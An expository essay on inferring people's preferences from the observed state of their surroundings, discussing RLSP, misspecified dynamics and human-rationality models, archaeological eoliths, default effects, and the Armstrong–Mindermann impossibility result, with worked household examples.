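Shah has argued that the need to know the dynamics is not very worrying. How dust behaves is an empirical fact that doesn't depend on anybody's values, so a powerful AI system should understand it well. But he concedes that slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the list of possible actions would cause big errors in the inferred reward. He guesses that a method based on observing many people's actions over a long period would be less fragile.

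The argument is convincing for general laws, since any capable language model has already learned that dust settles and iron rusts. It is less convincing for the history of one house. Whether a storm blew the window open in March, or whether the neighbour's cat sleeps on the hall table, is also an empirical fact, but a model can't learn it from physics alone.

Shah and colleagues point out that a robot also can't learn the dynamics, or how states change, from a single observed state. They suggest that it learn them while it acts, and revise the preferences it has inferred as its model of the world improves. This would be easy for dust, because a clean saucer that nobody touches for 100 days will end up dusty with probability 0.95 under one set of dynamics and 0.01 under the other. It would be harder for earthquakes, because the robot can't wait for another one.

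Even an observer that watches every action can be misled by slightly wrong dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that many standard models of behaviour lose their guarantees if the assumed dynamics are even slightly wrong. The reason is close to the one Skalse and Abate gave for discount factors. Suppose that when Alice opens the hallway window, the draught knocks over the umbrella stand one time in ten. Any reward can be altered by adding one point whenever she opens the window and the stand stays up, and subtracting nine whenever it falls. These changes cancel on average, so she behaves the same under either reward, and an observer that believes the one-in-ten figure cannot tell them apart. If the stand really falls 11% of the time, each opening loses her 0.1 points on average under the altered reward. If the changes are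 a thousand times larger, each opening loses her 100 points, and she would never open the window.

As with discount factors, this is a worst case. The same paper has a more practical warning that a reward inferred under one set of dynamics may not carry over to a place with slightly different ones. A household robot always faces this problem to some degree. It weighs more than Alice and perhaps can't feel a table wobble, so the same route past the vase is riskier for it than it was for her.

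Some methods are meant for cases where an expert and the learner act under different dynamics. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) tested one such method in four gridworlds and in a world of randomly placed objects, and it did better than the standard algorithm when the dynamics differed. But the method learns from an expert's behaviour, and a room shows only the results of behaviour. The RLSP tests all used exact dynamics, so they don't test learning from those results under a mismatch.

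### Accidents

Suppose Alice moved in ten days ago and the vase is broken. An indifferent Alice would have broken it by now with probability 0.40 and a careful one with probability 0.05, so the broken vase favours indifference by 8 to 1. But if an earthquake last week broke nine in ten vases along the street, the probabilities of finding it broken rise to 0.94 and 0.90, and the broken vase is almost no evidence about Alice. An observer that hasn't heard about the earthquake takes the damage as evidence that she is indifferent. It would then probably risk the replacement vase to save a few seconds.

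Allowing for earthquakes in general helps the observer only a little. If it assigns a 1% chance to one having happened in those ten days, the ratio falls only from 8 to 7. The rest of the hallway helps more, because an earthquake rarely affects only one object. Suppose all the books have fallen off the shelf, which happens nine times in ten in an earthquake and one time in 200 otherwise. The observer should now think an earthquake more likely than not, and the ratio for the vase falls to about 1.2. The observer can make this inference only if its features include fallen books and not just the number of broken vases.

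People tend to make this mistake more often when the outcome is bad. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* reports that six-month-olds who saw a mechanical claw block someone's goal went on to treat the claw as an agent, meaning a thing that acts with a purpose. Infants who saw it help, or only open or close a box, did not. Similarly, adults put neutral everyday events down to physical forces or chance but tend to blame very bad ones on a malevolent agent. An AI system that learned to interpret scenes from people's descriptions might pick up the same habit and assume that someone is to blame for every broken vase. This is speculation, but it would be simple to test with pictures of storm damage.

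### Things nobody arranged and things nobody could change

People need oxygen in the air, and the air contains it, but no one put it there for their benefit. Shah and colleagues note that RLSP would not infer the preference for oxygen, because the atmosphere meets it in spite of human action. The oxygen would be there whatever reward Alice had. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor issue for household robots but think it may matter for more capable systems.

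Besides missing a preference, an observer could make the worse mistake of inferring one that people don't have. People have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and Shah suggests that an observer might conclude that they like it that way. An accurate model of how the world works doesn't rule this out. Burning fuel produces both heat and carbon dioxide, so a wish for either one can explain why people burn it, much as RLSP could not tell a wish for a running train from a dislike of batteries. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to know that people like being warm.

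Quasars are a purer case. People have never been able to affect them, so no one's choices have ever depended on what people would like quasars to be.

RLSP gives a weight near zero both to features people don't care about and to features they never had a chance to influence, which is why its robot broke the faraway vase. A full posterior would distinguish the two, because the weight on an untested feature would stay as uncertain as it was at the start, while the weight on a feature Alice had ignored many times would be close to zero with some confidence. This matters most for a system that can change things people could not, because the past contains no evidence of people's preferences about those things.

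An observer with no model of how the world changes might rely on patterns instead. If it sees many whole vases and few broken ones, it keeps vases whole. Shah points out that the same rule would lead it to stop people from putting up warning signs near cliffs, because most cliffs don't have them. Most vases are whole because people took care of them, while most cliffs lack signs because nobody has got round to putting them up. The observer can tell these cases apart only by knowing how each came about.

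### How people tell order from intention

Order looks like a better clue to choice than frequency does. A row of shoes or a stack of stones in the woods seems to be someone's work, and people make this connection very early. Yale Scientific's *Through the Eyes of Children* describes experiments by the psychologists George Newman, Frank Keil and Karen Wynn. One-year-old infants saw a curtain drop in front of some blocks, which were then either tidier or messier than before. When a rolling ball seemed to have caused the change, the infants looked longer at order than at mess, a standard sign of surprise. When a ball with eyes seemed to have caused it, they looked about equally long at both. Children aged four to six also thought wind could mess up a playroom but not tidy one, although they had great difficulty explaining why.

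Children seem to connect order with agents before they understand how disorder arises. The American Scholar recounts a 1981 study in which Thomas Shultz and Marilyn Coddington asked children to draw how a box of marbles, sorted by colour, would look after a shake. Nine-year-olds knew that the marbles would mix more with each shake, but six-year-olds did not.

If people simply associated order with agents, they would mistake the order in crystals and anthills for choices, as a pattern-matching observer would. *Entropy, order and agency* (Schachner and Kim, 2018) tested whether adults do this. Sixty people saw a staircase whose steps played notes like a xylophone. In one version, the notes were in order, so a ball rolling down would play a descending scale. In the other, they were out of order, so the ball would play a jumble. A curtain then hid the staircase, a short tune played, and participants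 rated whether the ball or a cartoon character named Fred had made it, from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

| Tune | Steps on which a ball plays a descending scale | Steps on which a ball plays a jumble |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Jumbled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Participants connected the same orderly scale with Fred on one staircase and with the ball on the other. On the first staircase, a ball could play neither the ascending scale nor the jumble, so disorder was also a sign of Fred. Order by itself did not make participants more likely to choose Fred. They connected the scale with him slightly less than they did the jumble, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

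Schachner and Kim made the task easier by telling participants that there were only two possible culprits and showing them how the staircase worked. They also excluded 24 people who could not remember which steps played the highest and lowest notes, so the results describe only people who remembered correctly how the staircase worked. They suggest that when the cause is less clear, people could average over the possible causes, weighting each by how plausible it is, as in the table for the dusty vase. They also expect people to see agents where there are none whenever they don't know about the mechanism responsible, such as natural selection.

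In *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues (2021) describe a program that uses a physics engine to estimate how likely a scene is to arise naturally, and infers that someone was involved when that is unlikely. They found that people also respond to how a scene could have come about, not only to how it looks.

The absence of a trace can also be evidence. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger found in *What happened here?* (2021) that when children interpret a missing trace, they consider how hard it would have been to conceal. Interpreting a clean vase in a dusty house takes the same kind of reasoning.

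People also use flaws to tell whether a person made something. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in their review *Traces of Our Past*, report that people spot a block tower with small humanlike errors faster and more accurately than a perfectly aligned one, and that they tend to think an overly perfect object came from a factory. A slight misalignment is more probable if a person placed the blocks than if a machine did, so it is useful evidence that a person was there. It would be a mistake to infer that the person wanted the tower crooked.

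Jara-Ettinger and Schachner split the task into detecting that someone acted, reconstructing what they did, and explaining why. An observer that wrongly detects an action in the first step will confidently explain something that nobody did.

### Flints that nobody chipped

Archaeologists have faced this problem for more than a century. An eolith is a chipped flint that looks as if a human had worked it. According to the University of Kent's *Benjamin Harrison, 1837-1921*, people first thought eoliths were early tools and evidence that humans lived in Europe before the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. Most experts now regard them as natural debris. Holstrom-Loving (1994), in *Some criteria for recognizing stone artifacts*, writes that collectors often recognised eoliths by the great age of the surrounding deposits or by their old, primitive appearance. Neither is much evidence that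 a person made them.

Flint is especially misleading. Toolmakers preferred stone that is uniform and responds to force equally in all directions, because they could control how it broke. Holstrom-Loving points out that the same properties let natural forces break stone in similar ways. Rock expands and cracks as the weight above it wears away, and water freezes in the cracks and widens them. Mudflows press stones together hard enough to knock off flakes, and volcanic eruptions produce quite elaborate ones. In 1923, S. H. Warren proposed that pebbles had chipped many of the English eoliths as the limestone around them weathered, leaving the hollow edges that collectors took for scrapers and borers.

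Counting exposed much of the error of mistaking naturally chipped stones, called eoliths, for ancient tools. Harrison, a grocer in Kent, was the best-known English collector. *The Riddle of the Old Stones* reports that diggers in three pits in the same kind of gravel found at least one supposed eolith per square foot, which works out to 27 million in a square mile. Even if only one in a hundred was a tool, there would be 270,000 tools, which the article calls beyond belief. It still credits Harrison with finding some real ones. A household AI can make a similar check. If the dust is as thick on top of the wardrobe, where nobody reaches, as it is on the vase, then nobody put it on the vase.

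Archaeologists have since developed more specific tests, which Holstrom-Loving reviews.

| What they examine | Sign of a human maker | Where the test runs into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The stone lies where that kind of rock doesn't occur | Water can carry stones, and the geological map may be incomplete |
| Neighbouring stones | The flaked pieces stand out and do not shade gradually into ordinary broken cobbles | A few finds are not enough |
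| Broken surface | The bulge left by the break is next to the point of a blow, not in the middle | The bulge is hard to see on coarse rock |
| Layout | The pieces cluster | Erosion can produce clusters too |
| Shape | The maker prepared a striking surface, or struck from alternate sides | It rejects plain flakes that people may have used |

The test with the clearest numbers is Alfred Barnes's, which measures the angle between the scar that a flake leaves and the surface that took the blow. In collections of real tools, no more than 25% of the angles were above 90 degrees. In every natural collection, at least 40 to 50% were. When archaeologists applied the test to stones from Calico Hills in California, which some had proposed as a very early human site, the collection failed. Holstrom-Loving reports that this and other evidence eventually led to the site's rejection. On the flake itself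 the convention is reversed, so about 75% of the angles should be above 90 degrees if people made the flakes. Holstrom-Loving measured flakes from four Italian sites where people were undoubtedly the makers, and more than 90% of the angles at each site were above 90 degrees.

The test cannot show whether a person shaped a single stone. Suppose 25% of the flake scar angles in a human collection are above 90 degrees, compared with 45% in a natural one. One scar below 90 degrees then favours a human maker by only 1.4 to 1, while a hundred independent scars, 25 of them above 90 degrees, favour one by more than 5,000 to 1. Likewise, a single vase in a hallway is weak evidence of what people want. An observer would do better with a whole house, where it can check whether fragile things on low shelves have survived more often than expected by chance.

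Holstrom-Loving's own survey of a coastal plain in Italy shows how hard the tests are to apply. Her team found worn flakes on an ancient beach, assumed that waves had made them, and kept them as curiosities. They later changed their minds, because nearly all the flakes had prepared striking surfaces and matched human-made flakes found elsewhere in the area. The location test caused a different problem. The team had assumed that people must have carried any pebbles found away from the beaches on the geologists' map, and counted those pebbles as human finds. After several years they began to suspect that some of those places had natural pebbles underground that the map didn't show. They could not confirm this, so they could not be sure which pebbles people had moved.

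The team also found many broken pebbles on the beaches and almost none where there were no tools, which suggests that people had broken them. But farmers had since burned and ploughed the fields, and the heat of the day can crack stone, so the team could not say what had last broken any particular pebble. They left the broken pebbles out. For this reason, archaeologists work hard to understand how sites form and how later events disturb them. A state is the combined result of everything that happened to it, and the most recent event may have erased the traces of the relevant one.

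Sometimes there is more direct evidence. Microscopic wear can show that somebody used an edge, and flakes that fit back together can show the order in which a person struck them. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe a vulture's wing bone from a German cave, about 40,000 years old and pierced with rounded holes. They explain that a replica settled that the bone was a musical instrument, because the replica played recognisable notes when someone blew into it.

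Eren and colleagues write that non-primate animals, water and changes in temperature can all produce pieces that mimic deliberately made tools. Wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil also produce sharp flakes when they pound stones together, but researchers have not seen them use the flakes. The monkeys strike the stones on purpose, but the flakes are a by-product, so knowing that an agent made something is not enough to show that the agent wanted it. Similarly, Alice wore a strip in her hall carpet by walking to the door, but she never wanted the worn strip.

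The reverse can happen too. The University of Cambridge's *New origin proposed for humanities first stone technology* describes a proposal by Metin Eren, Alastair Key and 22 other specialists that early humans cut things with naturally sharp stones long before they made their own. If so, nature shaped some of the first tools and people only picked them up. The shape of such a stone is not evidence of what anyone wanted, but the wear on its edge and its distance from where it formed might be.

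## Past actors who made mistakes, neglected things or lacked the means

An observer that knows how long people lived in a place and what nature did there can still misread the place if it misjudges the people. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. An observer can't tell from the mess how clean he would like the room to be.

The Boltzmann formula gives the size of the mistake. Suppose a room gets untidy every day, and each evening Bob either tidies it or leaves it. A tidy room is worth 3 units to him, but he works long hours, so tidying is a burden of 4 units. Tidying leaves him one unit worse off, so he does it with probability 1/(1 + e^1), or on about 27% of evenings. An observer watches him for months and gets the 27% right, but assumes the burden is 1 unit, as it might be for someone with free evenings. With that burden,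 Bob would tidy on 27% of evenings only if he placed zero value on tidiness, so the observer concludes that he doesn't care about it at all. Watching for longer or checking the model's fit won't reveal the mistake, because the model fits perfectly.

An observer that sees only one state has less to go on. It doesn't know the 27%, only whether the room is tidy today.

| What the observer finds | If it assumes that tidying costs 1 | If it knows that tidying costs 4 |
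|---|---|---|
| Messy room | 6 to 1 that tidiness is worth 0 to Bob and not 3 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Tidy room | 3 to 1 that tidiness is worth 3 to Bob and not 0 | 15 to 1 |

When Bob is busy, a messy room is almost no evidence that he doesn't care about tidiness, but a tidy room is strong evidence that he does. An observer that wrongly assumes he has free time will therefore read too much into a mess and too little into a tidy room. If it instead treats him as equally likely to be busy or free and averages the likelihoods, a messy room favours indifference by only 2 to 1. Checking his calendar would be better still, since it could show whether he was busy.

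A lack of money can remove the choice altogether. If Bob can't afford to mend his boiler, he leaves it broken whatever he wants, so the broken boiler is no evidence of how warm he likes his home. A lack of skill leaves a state that nobody intended. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer that saw only the wrecks and assumed the players were competent would infer the wrong location for the pad.

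### Five reasons a state can differ from what people wanted

| Reason | Example | What an observer that overlooks it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Alice loves the vase but trips over it | She doesn't care about the vase |
| False beliefs | Bob leaves the mess for a cleaner who has cancelled | He doesn't mind the mess |
| Systematic biases | A smoker who wants to quit leaves a full ashtray | The smoker is happy to go on smoking |
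| Inattention | Bob has never opened the thermostat's menu | He likes the factory temperature |
| Lack of time, money or skill | Bob can't afford to mend the boiler | He doesn't mind the cold |

The Boltzmann model allows for random slips but not for the other errors on this list. Slips tend to cancel out over many choices, while the other errors bias choices in the same direction every time, as when programmers copy a bug from file to file. An observer that uses this model therefore becomes surer of the wrong answer as it collects more evidence.

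### Slips, and how many to expect

The Boltzmann model has a parameter for how error-prone a person is, usually written β, which multiplies every value before the exponential. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person's choices approach perfection. The hallway figures use β = 1. Suppose Alice is tired and her β is really 0.5. She then walks into the vase on 6.6% of days if she cares about it and on 18.7% if she doesn't. A vase that is broken after ten days favours indifference by 1.8 to 1, but an observer that assumes β = 1 would put the odds at 8 to 1.

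In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues simulated people with different rationality levels (β) in gridworlds and compared an observer that always assumed β = 1 with one that estimated β. The first observer did much worse when people made more errors than β = 1 implies. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, so the researchers advise erring on the low side. An observer that assumes a high β treats mistakes as deliberate choices, so when someone makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

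The advice to assume a low β suits the broken vase but not the intact one. If Alice's β is 1 and the observer cautiously assumes one half, it expects many more accidents, so it treats the vase's survival as much stronger evidence that she cares about it. After 100 days it calculates the strength of that evidence as about a million to one, when the correct figure is about 100 to one. The error arises because even an indifferent Alice prefers to walk round the vase to keep her socks dry, and her feelings about the vase affect only how often she lapses. If she never lapsed, the vase would be intact whatever she felt, so its survival would not be evidence that she cared.

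Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove a similar general result in *Human irrationality*. They construct problems in which a perfectly rational person behaves identically under every candidate reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities fully identify the reward. The evidence in the hallway therefore depends on Alice's imperfection, and the observer has to know roughly how imperfect she is.

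Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursued it. In a study with seven people, using this estimate improved what the observer learned from demonstrations that the experimenters had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference when people only had to choose between two examples, because they did that almost perfectly. An observer that finds a house can do something similar only if it happens to know what Bob wanted in one part of it. If he has said he wants the guest room spotless for his mother's visit, the room's condition shows how well he achieves something he wants.

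### Temptation and false beliefs

Some mistakes follow a pattern that an observer can model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who discount hyperbolically, meaning that a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and less over each later delay of the same length. Such a person may choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

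Bob's tidying is a plausible case, because the effort comes tonight and the benefit tomorrow. Suppose a tidy room is worth 6 units to him, tidying takes 4 units of effort, and a delay of d days divides a value by 1 + d. Tomorrow's 6 units count as 3 tonight, so he again tidies on 27% of evenings. An observer that knows the effort but not the discounting infers that a tidy room is worth 3 to him, half the true figure. If someone asked him to commit to tidying in 30 days, he would agree, because the benefit would count as 6/32 and the effort as only 4/31.

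Evans and colleagues tested their model on short walks to dinner. In one set of three walks, a simulated person ended up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers that this person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model, which includes temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and the probability rises if it assumes from the start that large random errors are unlikely. The model infers the person's preferences, beliefs and strength of bias together, so it can consider several explanations for the same walk. A long detour round the donut shop could mean that the person was avoiding temptation, or that they were heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it had closed.

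Routes like these hold much of the evidence, but they usually can't be recovered from the state of the world. Suppose the robot finds two donut boxes and one café receipt in the kitchen bin. It can count the purchases, but it can't tell whether the person set out for the café and gave in to donuts on the way. A robot that observes only states must already know about temptation, and it can learn little about what tempts this particular person.

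Chan and colleagues simulated people with several kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. An observer that ignored these biases and treated the people as Boltzmann-rational sometimes ended up further from the truth than if it had made no inference and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because the larger one is too many steps away for them to consider. The observer concludes that the two rewards are worth nearly the same.

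A bias can help the observer, however, if the observer models it correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four candidate rewards that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, and the observer's uncertainty fell by about half. Bob's lapses might be informative in the same way. If he lets the washing-up pile up for a week but never the laundry, an observer can learn more about his priorities than it would from a spotless house, but only if it knows he is busy.

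An observer can also attribute the wrong bias to someone. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

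### Defaults

People often leave things as they are because they never considered changing them. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that changed how employees joined its pension savings plan. Employees had previously had to sign up, but after the change the company enrolled them unless they opted out. Of the employees hired in the year before the change, 49% were in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired after it. Many of the later group also kept the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination that few of the earlier group had chosen.

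An observer that assumed the company's records showed what people wanted would conclude that about half of one group and nearly everyone in the other wanted a pension, even though the groups were similar and had been given different forms.

An observer could easily make the same mistake in a house. Suppose Bob's thermostat is at its factory setting of 20 degrees. If he preferred 18 and paid attention to the thermostat, he would have changed it with probability 0.95. An observer that assumes he pays attention therefore finds the setting 20 times more likely if he prefers 20 than if he prefers 18. If only three people in ten ever look at the thermostat's menu, the setting is only 1.4 times more likely. A thermostat set to 18 would be good evidence of a preference for 18 in either case, because somebody had to change it.

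Economists have worked out how to infer people's preferences from choices that a default has distorted. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. This rule is safe, but it gives no ranking for anyone who chooses whatever the default is. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start with the people whose choice doesn't depend on the default.

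Their reasoning applies to the pension figures if the two groups had the same wishes and a default never makes people choose the opposite. The 49% who joined under the old rule would then have joined under either rule, and the 14% who opted out under the new rule would have stayed out under either. The remaining 37% followed the default, so their choices aren't evidence of what they wanted. Among the 63% who would choose the same way under both rules, 78% wanted the pension. The share for the whole workforce could be anywhere from 49% to 86%. It would also be 78% if people who follow defaults want the same things as people who don't, but that may be false, since people who already know what they want have more reason to fill in a form.

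This method requires observing the same choice under two different defaults, but a single state contains only one default. An observer could apply it to two similar blocks of flats whose builders installed thermostats with different factory settings, but not to a single flat.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate wishes from mistakes

All of these corrections use some prior knowledge of how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that every observer needs such knowledge, even one who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, which no real observer does. They describe the person as a reward plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and so contains all of the person's skills, biases and errors. Any planner and reward that together produce the person's behaviour are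 a possible explanation of it.

If we assume nothing about how a person's reward leads to their actions, their behaviour is compatible with any reward, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and does exactly what the person does. So whatever a robot does to help, its loss is at least half of the greatest possible loss under some reward compatible with the person's behaviour.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Every valid explanation reproduces the person's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd explanations are nearly that simple. In Bob's case, they are:

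- Bob wants nothing, and simply behaves as he does.
- Bob wants, at every moment, to do precisely what he is doing.
- Bob wants to avoid everything he does, and always picks his worst option.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't let an AI distinguish an explanation from its opposite. If Bob likes tidy rooms and pursues his wishes fairly sensibly, then a Bob who hates tidy rooms and systematically acts against his own wishes would behave identically. Describing the second Bob takes only a few more symbols, to reverse the reward and the planner.

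In the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, though cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds. They admit that the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a programming language designed for the purpose, but in any language that makes it easy to reverse a reward, the mirror-image explanation would be about as short.

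Some obvious fixes also fail. If slow programs are penalised as well as long ones, the absurd explanations still get a low penalty. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three listed explanations, but an observer could still use one of them for half of all situations and another for the rest.

The theorem applies in full to an observer that sees only one state, because explanations that can't be told apart from behaviour can't be told apart from s0 either. RLSP avoids the theorem by assuming that everyone is Boltzmann-rational. This assumption, not the intact vase, rules out an Alice who wants to smash the vase and always does the opposite of what she wants.

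### Adding what behaviour leaves out

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, because they are judgments about which wishes are likely and which ways of pursuing them are reasonable. The theorem doesn't establish how strong these assumptions have to be, and quite weak ones may be enough.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, and also that either the observer already knew the person's reward on some tasks or the person was close to optimal. They tested this on 8,000 randomly generated gridworlds with twelve kinds of simulated person. Some were far-sighted, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. They scored each method by how much reward an agent earned when it pursued the inferred goals.

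| What the observer did | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed that people are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned the biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the biases, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned the biases with no starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theorem in practice. When the simulated person was optimal, this observer correctly predicted 72% of their moves in new gridworlds, compared with 64% for the observer that started from an optimal planner. Yet the better predictor had learned almost nothing useful about what the person wanted. Good predictions are therefore a poor sign that an AI system has understood someone's wishes.

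To learn the biases, the observer had to represent the person's planning with a neural network, which is only approximate. When the person planned optimally, an exact planning model earned 98% of the maximum, while the network earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though a network that planned better would reduce it. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a more structured alternative that estimates a few interpretable quantities, such as how optimistic a person's beliefs are and how well the person tolerates surprise.

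One state is far too little data for either approach. An observer would have to learn how people plan from many people elsewhere whose goals it knew, then apply that to Bob's room. This assumes that Bob plans as they do. Even Shah, Gundotra and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that one person plans the same way across different kinds of task.

People judge one another all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Evans and colleagues found some of this agreement when they showed 120 people the simulated walks, along with earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café, and asked them to rate explanations. The participants rated giving in to temptation highest for the walk that ended at the donut shop, and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. An AI system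 could use these shared judgements, and a language model trained on what people write about each other has probably absorbed many of them, including unfair ones such as the idea that messy people are lazy.

Knowing how the person reasoned would also help, if it were possible. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who must call or fold against an opponent who seems very confident. The player calls. The player may want the money and have counted the cards, or may be in love with the opponent, want to lose, and have been misled by the opponent's confidence. The two rewards are opposites, but both lead to the same call. Knowing the player's reasoning would settle which one is right, but nobody can work out that reasoning from the table afterwards, just as a robot can't work out Bob's reasoning from the state of his floor.

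The simplest remedy is to ask people what they want. If Bob is shown two photographs of his room, one tidy and one messy, and asked which he prefers, the effort of tidying doesn't affect his choice. Ghosal and colleagues found that such comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are error-prone, because choosing between two options leaves fewer ways to go wrong. The answer is still behaviour, so in principle the theorem covers it too, and the order of the questions can change what people say they value. But few people who want a tidy room will choose the photograph of the messy one.

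### How much a wrong model of people distorts the reward

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters which errors an observer can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determined which ones are tolerable for observers with unlimited data about someone's behaviour. If an observer assumes people are optimal, any error in that assumption could mislead it. An observer that assumes they are Boltzmann-rational still learns which behaviour is best, as long as the person's best action in each situation is also their most likely one. That condition holds for many kinds of noisy behaviour, but not for the smoker, whose most likely action is to light another cigarette.

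If the Boltzmann observer must correctly rank all ways of behaving, and not only find the best, β is the only thing it can be wrong about. With unlimited data, an error in β multiplies every inferred weight by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. The error still matters for a household robot like the one in the RLSP tests, because the robot adds the inferred reward to a specified one. If Alice's β is one half and the robot assumes 1, it learns weights half as large as the true ones. It then gives protecting the vase half as much weight as it should against getting to the door.

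Hong and colleagues asked what happens when the observer's model of the person is close to right. Their first result is that, for any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as they like to the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half of the largest possible value. They do this by giving the person a peculiar bias at exactly the actions the observer happened to see, which is unlikely to occur by chance.

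Their second result is more reassuring. If the person's choices respond smoothly to the reward, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Roughly, smoothness means that if someone becomes less likely to choose vanilla as chocolate gets better, they won't become more likely to choose it again when chocolate gets better still. In their tests, this pattern held for simulated short-sightedness and false beliefs about the world, and for the bias of the ten Lunar Lander players. The closer the observer's model came to how those people played, the smaller the error in the inferred reward.

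However, the guarantee is loose. For a person with four possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a true discount factor of 0.98, an observer that assumes 0.99 gets a bound of 400 on the mismatch in behaviour, which is too large to guarantee anything. Skalse and Abate's later proof that slightly wrong discount factors can do damage concerns the worst case, as does the discouraging result from Hong and colleagues. The encouraging evidence comes from biases that people plausibly have, tested in small environments with a single unknown number to infer.

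The guarantee is even less reliable for an observer who sees only one state. It assumes that only one reward fits the data best, but a state often has several good explanations. It also needs the smoothness, which can disappear when the observer adds up all the pasts that might have led to s0. In the battery room, two different wishes explained the same state, so the likelihood could have two separate peaks. A small change in the model of the person might then move the best fit from one peak to the other.

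In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer that knew what kind of bias a person had, but not how strong it was, did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Modelling short-sightedness helped even when the formula was wrong. A rough estimate of Bob's lack of time helps in the same way. An observer that realises he is busy but puts the cost of tidying at 3, when it is really 4, would infer from his 27% tidying rate that tidiness is worth 2 to him. The true value is 3, and an observer that thought his evenings were free would infer zero. After seeing only one messy evening, the observer that underestimates the cost would favour indifference by 1.9 to 1. The correct odds are 1.3 to 1, and the observer that thinks his evenings are free would get 6 to 1.

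## States produced by many people with conflicting aims

Suppose Bob now shares a flat with Carol. He prefers 18 degrees, she prefers 24, and the thermostat is set to 21 when the observer arrives.

RLSP assumes that one person produced the state of the flat, so it looks for one set of wishes that would make all of Bob and Carol's actions probable. This does little harm if they want the same things, but if they don't, the best fit can be a wish that neither has.

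### A thermostat at 21 degrees

Suppose that being d degrees away from the temperature you prefer lowers your comfort by d²/3 units, so three degrees lower it by 3 units and six degrees by 12. A single Boltzmann-rational occupant is then about 20 times as likely to set the dial to 21 if they prefer 21 as if they prefer 18 or 24. An observer that initially thinks the three preferences equally likely, and then sees the dial at 21, becomes 91% sure that the occupant prefers 21.

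The dial is actually at 21 because Bob and Carol compromised. At 21 they lose 3 units each, or 6 in total, while at 18 or 24 one of them would lose 12. The observer's mistake does no harm as long as both are at home. But if Carol goes away for a week, a robot that keeps the flat at 21 keeps Bob too warm for no reason. If the landlord installed heating that could warm each bedroom separately, Bob and Carol would each gain 3 units with his room at 18 and hers at 24. The robot would count this change as a loss of 6 units for its imaginary occupant and leave both rooms at 21.

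Economists have long argued about the same shortcut, which in their models means replacing everyone in an economy with one person whose choices match the group's combined choices. Kirman (1992) criticises such models in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* and describes an example by Jerison in which this representative prefers one situation to another, although both of the people it represents prefer the second. The representative makes the same choices as the group in both situations, so checking its predictions against the group's choices would not reveal the problem.

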